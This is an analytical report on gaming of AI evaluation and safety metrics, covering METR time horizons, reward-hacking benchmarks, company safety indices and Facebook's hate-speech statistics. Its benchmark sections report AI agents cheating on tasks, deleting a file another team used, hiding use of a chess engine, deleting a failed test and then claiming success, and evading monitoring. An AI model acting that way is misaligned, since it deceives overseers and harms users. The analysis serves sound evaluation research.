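By June 2026, cheating had become frequent enough to change results on METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

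Counting runs that cheat as failures gives the lowest value, and counting them as successes gives the highest. Leaving them out gives a value in between. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a model attempts tasks of a certain length 100 times. It succeeds honestly in 40 runs, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 30.

| Treatment of the 30 cheating runs | Successes | Runs counted | Success rate |
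|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Leave out | 40 | 70 | 57% |
| Count as successes | 70 | 100 | 70% |

The horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. Under the strict rule, this model's success rate is already below 50% on these tasks, so its horizon is shorter than they are. Under the other two rules the rate is still above 50%, so the evaluators have to look for the crossing among longer tasks. If they have few or no longer tasks, they must extend the fitted curve beyond the data, where small differences in the success rate produce large differences in the estimated hours. METR had warned a month earlier in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The two higher values for GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore poor estimates, even apart from the cheating.

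How to score runs in which the model cheated depends on what the score is for. A customer who wants to know how often the model does the job as asked should count cheating as failure. That rule is less suitable for judging how capable, and so how dangerous, the model could be, because a model that cheated might have managed the task honestly if made to try. Leaving those runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the rest, which is doubtful because a model may well cheat most where it is stuck.

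A company would prefer the longest horizon when advertising a capable product and the shortest when a regulator asks whether the model is approaching a dangerous level. METR publishes all three values, which makes it harder to quote only the convenient one without anyone noticing.

### Cheating rates on the Frontier Hazard Tracker

If cheating can distort other scores, it makes sense to measure it directly. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, does this with one of its 17 benchmarks. By then the tracker had 78 model reports, 20 of them with a result on reward hacking. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments and the evaluators repeat each variant five times.

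| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom scores is too wide for chance to explain, but differences near the top are less certain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. In a scenario with only one variant, and therefore five runs, one instance of cheating adds 0.8 points to the average, which equals GPT-6.2 Astra's entire score. Gray Swan does publish intervals, whereas Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing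 results.

In this test, Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer as cheating, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The result for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore somewhat closer than the name "reward hacking" suggests to the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was exceeding what users had authorised.

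Gray Swan, which runs the tracker, depends for its business on the companies it rates, although it funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the laboratories the firm serves. It also notes that Zico Kolter, the firm's co-founder, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises both private testing and safety training that changes clients' models. On 2 December the firm added a credit for Meta to the reward-hacking benchmark, which suggests that at least one client had some part in the benchmark.

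The results do not look like favours to clients, though. The laboratories at the bottom of the table are also clients, according to Forbes, and the order changes on the prompt-injection test, where Google's newest models are among the strongest. But an OpenAI model comes first on reward hacking, and the ranking alone is not enough to rule out bias from Kolter's board seat. Keeping the test items private keeps them out of training data but makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the work.

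### How a cheating rate could be gamed

Developers released the models in the tracker's first edition before the ranking was public, so they could not have tuned those models in response to it. Later editions will not have this advantage. Journalists now quote the rates and buyers may act on them, so a low rate is worth money, and developers can get one in several ways without making a model more trustworthy.

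The most obvious way to raise a model's test scores without making it safer is to train it on scenarios like those in the benchmark. Keeping the test items private makes them difficult to copy, but a developer can still write similar ones if it knows what kinds of situation are tested. A model could learn to leave scoring code alone and still take shortcuts that no scenario covers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in a set of coding tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one, and studies whether warnings in the prompt also deter agents from using loopholes the warnings don't describe. Automatic detection helps because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, but an agent that finds a loophole other than the planted ones may go uncounted. Another design is to set an impossible task, which a model can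 pass only by cheating. NIST reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, with more capable models generally cheating more.

A developer could also lower the cheating rate by making the model give up sooner, since an agent that abandons every difficult task never cheats on one. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to giving up and worse at staying within its limits, and a developer could reverse both changes to get a better score. A cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the publisher also shows how often the model completed the tasks honestly.

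Small changes in a test's wording can change the measured rate of reward hacking as much as any training. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra at chess against a strong program, with instructions saying that the game would measure "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed the engine in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out through its own reasoning. In five games with the definition, the model never used the engine and lost every game. Five games are too few to estimate the new rate precisely, since a model that used the engine 40% of the time would still avoid it in all five about 8% of the time. But the drop from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is far too large to be due to chance.

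Hoang suggests that the first instructions were ambiguous and that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count tools as part of its ability. On that view, the original test exaggerated cheating. The model's failure to mention the engine is harder to excuse, because a player who thought the engine was allowed would have no reason to leave it out. Either way, whoever writes the instructions can strongly affect the rate. A rater could get a high rate with vague instructions, and a developer running its own test could get a low one by spelling out every rule, even if its customers never would.

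This is also why cheating rates from different tests are not comparable. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The rates ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Even the highest of these would be fairly low in Gray Swan's table. The two tests differ in the models they cover, the number of opportunities to cheat, and the definition of cheating. A developer free to choose between them would have reason to choose *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where the reported rates are lower.

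Corrections to a test can introduce bias too, even when each one is justified. *Gray Swan*, a set of notes on the firm's work for Anthropic, records that the two companies found and fixed grading errors in another of Gray Swan's benchmarks while testing Claude Mythos Preview. A rated company has more reason to look for errors that lowered its score than for errors that raised it, so the score can drift upwards unless someone looks equally hard for both.

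Records of ordinary use are harder for a developer to tune a model to in advance. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success each appeared in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The paper does not rank models by these rates, and comparing models on them would be difficult because people give different models different work. The rates do show that the behaviour occurs outside tests, and often enough that a widely used product would have a great many such sessions.

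## Raising a company's safety grade without changing its practice

Company scorecards mostly measure disclosure (what a company says about itself) and only partly measure conduct (what it does). Raters cannot test a company repeatedly and count its mistakes, as they can with a model, and they do not see managers decide whether to release a model that failed a test. They rely on what the company publishes, what it tells them when they ask, and what journalists and courts uncover.

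A company can raise its safety grade by improving its disclosure without changing its conduct. It can publish a description of what it already does, reword an old policy to fit the rater's criteria, or sign a statement of principles. None of this is necessarily dishonest, and some of it helps the public, but readers may mistake the better grade for evidence of safer conduct.

### Three editions of the transparency index

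Researchers have published Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index three times, so it shows how company scores change. Each of its 100 indicators is worth one point. Because the index is meant to measure transparency, a company that reveals more has really improved. A company games the index when it earns a point with an answer that gives readers no useful information.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions of the index. In October 2023, the team searched for public information on 10 companies and let the companies dispute the results. The average score was 37. In May 2024, the team kept the same 100 indicators but asked developers to submit their own reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. For the 2025 edition, the team rewrote most of the indicators. Seven companies submitted reports, the team compiled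 reports on six others, and the average fell to 41.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| IBM | not rated | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not rated | 56 | 72 |
| Mistral | not rated | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all rated companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Amazon's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index more than tripled in the seven months between the first two editions. A company could hardly transform how it builds AI in that time, but it could answer more questions about its existing practices. In 2024 companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and this information accounted for about half of the points earned by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. Some of it was valuable. For example, several developers revealed for the first time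 how much computation they had used to train their flagship models. Other answers took little effort, such as a statement that the company had used no human labour to create its training data.

Part of the 2024 rise may also have come from searchers finding documents that already existed. While preparing the 2025 edition, the team ran an AI agent alongside its own search on six companies, and the agent found relevant information the team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. If the 2023 searchers missed as much, some companies scored low that year because the searchers hadn't found the relevant documents. The companies could point out such omissions at the time, so it is unclear how many still affected the final scores.

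### Why the average fell in 2025

The fall from 58 to 41 has at least four possible explanations: companies disclosed less, the indicators became harder, the newly added companies pulled the average down, or the gains of 2024 were shallow.

The effect of the new companies is the easiest to work out. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index in 2025 and averaged 21.5, while the nine companies that returned from 2024 averaged about 49. Five other companies had left and, judging from the published scores, had averaged in the low to mid 60s. The fall then divides roughly as follows:

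| Source of the fall | Points |
|---|---|
| Five companies with above-average scores left | about 3 |
| Four companies with low scores joined | about 8.5 |
| Scores fell among the nine companies in both editions | about 6 |
| Total | about 17 |

About two-thirds of the fall therefore comes from the team rating a different set of companies. Seven of the nine returning companies did score lower than before, but it would be badly wrong to conclude that AI companies had become 17 points less transparent.

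The remaining 6 points are much harder to explain. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted and 55 were new. Wan and colleagues made the criteria stricter because some earlier points had gone to disclosures that were not useful. In 2024 a developer could earn a point for any clear description of its model's capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn. For example, developers had to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them.

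Some companies did disclose less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing the size of its training data. Meta described which behaviours it permitted and prohibited in Llama 2 but not in Llama 4, and it released no technical report on Llama 4. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and a change in who prepared the report cannot explain this, because Meta wrote its own submission in both years.

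The cause of Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is less clear. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, when the Stanford team had to rely on what it could find. The team also rated a different product in 2025, the closed model Mistral Medium 3, whereas the earlier entry covered a model whose weights anyone could download. Releasing a closed model is a real change in practice, but it is unclear how much of the 37-point drop comes from that change and how much from the missing report.

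It is unclear from the published results whether companies lost points because the indicators became harder or because their earlier gains were shallow, and the two explanations partly overlap. If a company earned a point in 2024 for writing "text generation" and lost it in 2025, the indicator had become harder because the earlier answer was shallow. Comparing results on the 36 adapted indicators and the 55 new ones would help. A loss on an adapted indicator suggests that the old answer was shallow, whereas a zero on a new indicator may only mean that nobody had asked before. The cleanest test of whether companies disclosed less would be the average change on the 9 unchanged indicators for the nine returning companies. Wan and colleagues give examples of changed answers but not that average.

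### What it takes to earn a point

Companies can influence their transparency scores by putting effort into the assessment. In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that left the job to the Stanford team averaged 25. The companies that wrote reports may simply have been more open, so Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that require something public, such as downloadable model weights, which the team could have found without help. The gap was much narrower on these indicators, with averages of 4.6 points for companies that wrote reports and 3.5 for the others. This is partly because all 13 companies earned two of the six points; on the other four indicators, the averages were 2.6 and 1.5. Companies that write reports seem to be more open, and writing the report probably raises their scores further.

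A company can also raise its score by corresponding with the raters. After the team sent out its first scores, companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Many of these changes presumably corrected honest mistakes, but nearly a quarter of the final average came from a few weeks of emails and meetings. A company without staff available for that work would have missed those points.

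A score also depends on which points a company goes after, because each indicator counts the same however much work it demands.

| What the company discloses | Companies earning the point, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| A list of the safeguards it trained into the model | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
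| Risk tests that outsiders can reproduce | 1 |
| Tests of safeguards that outsiders can reproduce | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and test items | 0 |

Many companies list their safeguards, but few show that the safeguards work. A buyer would probably learn more from one reproducible test than from both lists, but the lists earn twice as many points as the test. The zero in the last row means no company adequately discloses how far test items have leaked into its training data.

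Under the 2025 rules, a company that lacks a piece of information can still earn a point by naming the party that holds it. This is fair to a small firm that rents its computers and cannot measure their energy use, but it makes some scores easy to misread. Writer scored 100% on usage data, although no company in the index gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer and IBM had explained that they lack this information because their business customers hold it.

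For the first time, the team also gave companies sample answers. Answers became more standardised and addressed the criteria more directly, and almost all of IBM's followed the samples' format. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95. Its answers are substantive and include an estimate that its model cost $10 million to build, so it would be unfair to call this gaming. But another company could copy the format with less substance, and the raters would have to check for this 100 times per company.

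### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is more ambitious because it grades safety practices, not only openness about them. It relies on reputational pressure to raise standards. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted the 37 indicators into six domains. Each of the seven expert panelists graded the domains in their field against absolute standards, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. A company's overall grade is the average of its six domain scores.

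| Company | Overall grade (score) | Grade for safety frameworks | Has published a framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | No |
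| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No | No |

The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies tell it, so any gap between a company's statements and its conduct makes the company's grade less accurate. The institute also acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it chose indicators on which outsiders could see meaningful differences between companies. For instance, it does not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish what they spend on it, so a company could cut that spending without affecting its grade.

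Some indicators reward participation directly. Five of the ten in the information-sharing domain record whether a company has reported to a G7 process, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, joined the commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit, endorsed a statement against building superintelligence, or completed the institute's own survey. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, the survey would be worth one-sixtieth of the overall grade, or about 0.07 points on a 4.3-point scale. That is more than the 0.01 points by which Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Reviewers choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether answering the survey put Z.ai ahead.

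There is a good case for rewarding companies that answer the survey, because it asks about matters they seldom publish, such as whether outside testers have financial ties to the company, and more will answer if it helps their grade. But a company that answers can benefit both from answering and from reviewers using its answers in other domains. The five companies that responded are also the top five in the ranking. As with the transparency index, this may be because better companies respond, because responding raises the grade, or both.

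Signatures are even weaker evidence. Four companies in the index have no safety framework, a published document that sets out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers raised these companies' framework grades only for signing relevant commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". Results from the transparency index support that criticism. The eight companies that had signed the EU code at least in part scored 11 points higher on average than the other five, but the signatories' scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI. Mistral, which had signed the code in full, scored 18.

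Signing did little for these companies' grades. None of the four got more than a D− for frameworks. Expert graders can discount an empty gesture that would earn credit on a checklist. They also noticed when a company's practice did not match its policy. The index has separate indicators for the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy and for how it has treated employees who speak up. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. Comparing policy with practice works only if somebody reports the mistreatment. Some reviewers noted in favour of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral that there were no reports of retaliation, but there would also be no reports if a company had thoroughly silenced its staff.

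Outside testing can also look better than it is. OpenAI earned the best marks for risk assessment partly because it works with a wide range of external testers. It also told the institute that external testing finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. Testing before public release protects customers, but it comes too late to prevent any harm the model might do on the company's own systems during that internal use.

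### Fuller frameworks and weaker pledges

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute found that all four had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a red line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says on the institute's website that companies are planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

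Anthropic still has the best framework grade of the nine. Reviewers praised its definitions, thresholds and threat modelling, but one of them also judged that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgements can be right, because a detailed document can make weak promises. The four indicators in this domain cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. None of them directly measures whether it has kept last year's promises. A company could therefore add 20 pages on threat modelling, delete the one sentence that might prevent a product launch, and still get a higher grade.

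A written commitment is useful to a reader mainly as a prediction of what the company will do under pressure. Let *k* be the chance that a pause pledge is still in force when a model approaches the red line, *h* the chance that the company pauses if it is, and *u* the chance that it would pause with no pledge at all. Then:

increase in the chance of a pause due to the pledge = *k*(*h* − *u*)

Suppose the chance of a pause is 80% with the pledge in force (*h*) and 10% without it (*u*). A pledge that the company cannot withdraw then raises the chance of a pause by 70 percentage points. If the pledge has only a one-in-four chance of surviving until it matters (*k*), the increase is 17.5 points. A reviewer can judge a pledge's strictness from its text, but the text is a poor guide to *k*. The company's record is a better guide, and all four of these companies have rewritten their pledges.

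The companies could reply, with some justification, that a conditional promise is more honest than an absolute one they were never likely to keep. Suppose a company pledges to pause if its rivals do and is certain to retain that pledge, and its rivals would pause in 20% of cases. With the same values of *h* and *u*, the pledge raises the chance of a pause by 14 percentage points, nearly as much as the unreliable absolute pledge. But it has no effect if no rival pauses, which is the situation the original pledges addressed.

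Laws may make written commitments harder to abandon. The Future of Life Institute points to the independent audits required by a new Illinois law and to enforcement of the EU's AI Act, though its panel warns that companies could treat both as box-ticking. If a regulator can penalise a company for ignoring its own safety framework, the framework becomes better evidence of what the company actually does, but the company also has a reason to promise less in it.

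### Mistral's objection

The French developer Mistral entered the index for the first time in 2026 and came last. It releases many open-weight models, which users can download and modify. In an AFP report published by Boursorama, *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, the company argues that the index suits closed models and penalises open ones. It says businesses that use open models decide how to deploy them and can build safety controls for their own circumstances. Mistral also says that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

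Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that Mistral had not answered the survey. "We reached out many, many times," he says in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. His reply explains why the panel had little information about Mistral, but it does not address the objection, because a questionnaire can be unsuitable for open models whether or not Mistral fills it in.

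The objection is partly right. One indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is hardly possible once users have the model on their own computers. Arguably, this is a real danger of open models and the index should count it, but then the low mark reflects a disagreement about openness as much as any carelessness by Mistral.

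But most of the index applies equally to developers of open and closed models. Mistral could publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and test its models for dangerous capabilities before release, whatever it does with the weights. Boursorama notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release many open-weight models, and all three scored higher than Mistral. A penalty for openness might explain why all four companies are in the lower part of the ranking, but not why Mistral is below the other three. Mistral also did badly on the transparency index, which rated a closed Mistral model and gave developers of open models higher scores on average.

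### Whether grades have changed what companies do

If grades change what companies do, a scorecard can be worth having even when some gains are superficial. The best evidence that companies respond comes from the transparency index and mostly concerns disclosure. Wan and colleagues report that every company rated in both 2023 and 2024 published new information for the second edition. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they secured their models against theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described such measures, and Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of them to do so. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures are not a clean before-and-after comparison.

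Disclosure can lead to changes inside a company, although describing a security measure is not the same as adopting one. Staff have to gather facts from different teams to answer 100 detailed questions, and companies set up internal processes to do this for the 2024 edition. Someone who has to write down how the company protects its models may discover that it doesn't protect them well. This seems plausible, but Wan and colleagues document the new reporting processes and no resulting improvements in security.

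An index can also affect companies through the law, which binds even those that do not care about their ranking. The researchers say that the EU drew on the 2023 edition for the transparency rules in its AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. However, the researchers are not neutral judges of their own influence, and one of the index's leaders also helped write the EU's code of practice.

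On the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta is the most promising case of a grade changing a company's conduct. It rose from sixth place to fourth, and reviewers credited it with carrying out more internal and external evaluations. It also pays outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. These measures cost money, so they are better evidence of changed conduct than a new policy document would be. But Meta had other reasons to act. The institute itself links the fuller frameworks at Meta and other companies to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, and reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude changed after a leadership reshuffle. The grade may have contributed, but the timing doesn't show whether it did.

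Companies can also respond to a grade by withdrawing. xAI had answered the institute's survey for every earlier edition but not in 2026, when it dropped from fourth place to seventh. The nine companies that returned to the transparency index in 2025 had all submitted reports in 2024, but two of them, Anthropic and Mistral, did not submit one in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part that year and received no score. If companies can avoid a bad grade by declining to take part, reputational pressure falls mainly on those willing to be judged. The Stanford team limited this problem by rating six companies that had not submitted reports.

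Even companies that take part may aim only for the middle of the ranking. Five of the largest American developers, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46 on the 2025 transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a very good one. If so, grades may keep companies from scoring at the bottom without leading any of them to excel.

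To show that a grade changed a company's practice, researchers would need to find a difficult change that came soon after a poor mark and affected the item the raters had criticised, but not similar items they hadn't. The Future of Life Institute's recommendations could lead to such changes. Its website presents them as ways for companies to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, fit that description, but others would change how a company operates. For example, the institute wants OpenAI to assess the risks of using a new model internally before broad internal use begins, and to remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group. If OpenAI did either before the law required it, and said that the institute's index was the reason, that would be much stronger evidence than another long framework.

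## Incident counts and detection rates on operating dashboards

Some dashboards report what happens when systems are in real use, such as how many harmful posts a platform removed or how often a test driver had to take over from a self-driving car. With these figures, nobody has to guess whether behaviour in a test will carry over to ordinary use, but somebody still has to notice each event and decide whether to record it.

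A rate on a dashboard has a numerator (the events counted) and a denominator (the amount of activity in which they occurred), and it depends on a rule for what counts as an event. Suppose a company records 10 incidents in 1,000 sessions with its AI agent, a rate of 1%. The rate would halve, with no change in the amount of harm, if the company failed to notice five of the incidents, added 1,000 sessions in which nothing could go wrong, or decided that five of the incidents were too minor to record.

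### Facebook's proactive rate

For years Facebook published a proactive rate for hate speech. Its parent company, Meta, defines this on its page *Proactive rate* as the share of posts it acted on that it had found before any user reported them. The rate was about 24% when Facebook first published it. According to AdExchanger, it reached 88.8% in the first quarter of 2020 and 95% in the second.

The 95% is a share of only the posts that Facebook acted on, so hate speech that Facebook misses doesn't affect it. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all hate speech that Facebook catches. In each of the invented examples below, users publish 1,000 hateful posts.

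| Removed before any report | Removed after a user's report | Proactive rate | Share of all hateful posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 98% | 4.1% |
| 40 | 10 | 80% | 5% |
| 200 | 50 | 80% | 25% |

The platform in the first row has the highest proactive rate but removes the least hate speech. If the platform in the second row made reporting so tedious that nine of the ten successful reports were never filed, its figures would match those in the first row. Its proactive rate would rise by 18 points, even though its detection software had not changed and more hate speech stayed up.

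Something like this seems to have happened at Facebook. In October 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal company documents, and Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reprinted the opening of the report. Two years earlier, Facebook had cut the time human reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made its AI look more successful in the public statistics than it was. Slashdot's *New Internal Documents Contradict Facebook's Claims that AI Can Enforce Its Rules* (2021) quotes more of the report, which says that Facebook was spending $104 million a year on reviewing suspected hate speech and that a manager proposed "hate speech cost controls". Facebook told the *Journal* that the savings went into better algorithms and that it had since removed some of the obstacles to reporting.

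If the purpose was to save money, this was proxy corruption but not metric gaming. The effect on the published rate is the same either way.

The documents also contained estimates of how much hate speech Facebook missed. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that the posts automated systems removed accounted for just 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. He thought it would be very difficult to exceed 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. In March 2021 another team estimated 3–5%. Frances Haugen, the former employee who copied the documents, cited a similar figure on television, and CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes the internal study's estimate that Facebook "may action as little as 3-5% of hate".

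These internal estimates are compatible with the published rate, which by then was over 97%, because the published rate is a share of the posts removed, while the estimates are a share of all hate speech. The estimates may understate how much the systems prevented, because they count views and a post that software deletes within seconds has hardly any.

### Prevalence as the better measure

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). He conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and said the company judged itself by prevalence, the share of content views that are of hate speech. Prevalence was about 0.05%. Rosen also objected to counting only removals, because Facebook shows a post to fewer people when it suspects a violation but is not sure enough to delete it.

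Rosen was right that prevalence is the better measure. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020) explains that Facebook samples the content people see and has reviewers label what breaks the rules. The sample includes posts that neither the software nor any user has flagged, so a missed post raises prevalence but leaves the proactive rate unchanged. Rosen's claim that the company had consistently called prevalence the most important measure is fair but incomplete. Two months earlier, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) had listed prevalence first among the long-term trends, but the same list included the proactive rate and a 15-fold rise in removals, both of which are easier to mistake for a measure of success.

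A low prevalence can still mean a great deal of hate speech. Facebook's first published figure was 0.10%, for the third quarter of 2020. According to Fortune (2020), the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, calculated that this could mean up to 10 billion views of hate speech a week. The denominator also matters, because if people view twice as much content and prevalence halves, they see as much hate speech as before.

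Prevalence also depends on how reviewers label the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) shows increases in the prevalence of nudity, violent content and bullying on Facebook, and attributes them largely to better reviewer training and workflow changes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the same explanation for a rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. If the explanation is correct, the earlier figures were too low, and better measurement made the platforms look worse.

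According to the 2026 report, Meta will start using AI to help measure prevalence. This could make labels more consistent. But if similar models both remove posts and label the sample, any kind of hate speech they fail to recognise would stay on the platform and be missing from the measurement.

An audit does not remove this dependence on rules. The auditing firm EY examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded, in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), that they were fairly stated under the specified criteria. Such an opinion is good evidence that a company followed its own method, but not that the method captures what users would call hate speech.

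### Meta's figures since the change of policy

In January 2025 Meta changed both how it enforces its rules and what some of them prohibit. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that Meta's systems would keep searching for illegal and severe violations, but that the company would rely more on users' reports for less severe ones. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the time that the company would "catch less bad stuff" and also take down fewer innocent posts.

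Facebook's hate speech removals then fell by 79%, from about 5.8 million items in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to evidence given to Australia's royal commission on antisemitism and reported in Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission*. On Instagram, removals fell from 7.4 million to 2 million. Anyone who read removals as a count of incidents would conclude that hate speech on Facebook had fallen just as sharply. Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, told the commission that he did not know whether the change in enforcement explained the whole fall. He accepted that "there may be content that we don't remove because it is not reported".

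The proactive rate also fell. Social Media Today put the drop for hateful conduct at 7% in the first quarter of 2025. The lower rate reflected less searching by Meta's systems, but readers could not have known that from the rate alone, because better user reporting would also have lowered it.

Meta again cited prevalence in its defence after the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported a surge in threats and abuse against American politicians. A spokesman replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports both claims, and both could be true. Threats are a different category from hateful conduct, and comments about politicians are a tiny part of everything people view, so abusive ones could multiply without visibly changing a platform-wide average.

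SMEX, a Lebanese digital-rights group, objects that Meta's figures from before and after January 2025 are not comparable. It argues that a company that searches less will find fewer violations. This argument applies to removal counts but not to prevalence, which is estimated from a sample. SMEX's stronger argument is that Meta also changed what counts as a violation, and a narrower definition lowers prevalence even if people post the same content.

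Suppose 5 views in every 10,000 break the old rules and the new rules permit 2 of the 5. Prevalence immediately drops from 0.05% to 0.03%. If it later returns to 0.05% and the mix of posts stays the same, hate speech as the old rules defined it has risen by two-thirds, but the dashboard shows its original value. Meta could measure the effect of the rule change by having reviewers label one sample of posts under both sets of rules.

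Meta now publishes its figures twice a year and still gives prevalence, removals and the proactive rate for hateful conduct. It has also added enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the first half of 2026 this averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. The new measure is useful for detecting excessive removal, which neither prevalence nor the proactive rate shows. It should be read alongside prevalence, though, because a platform can raise its precision by removing only the most blatant posts.

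The share of removals that are mistakes is also more informative than Meta's earlier announcement that it had halved its mistakes in the United States. A platform that goes from 15 mistakes in 100 removals to 7 in 40 has more than halved its mistakes, but the chance that a removal is wrong has risen from 15% to 17.5%.

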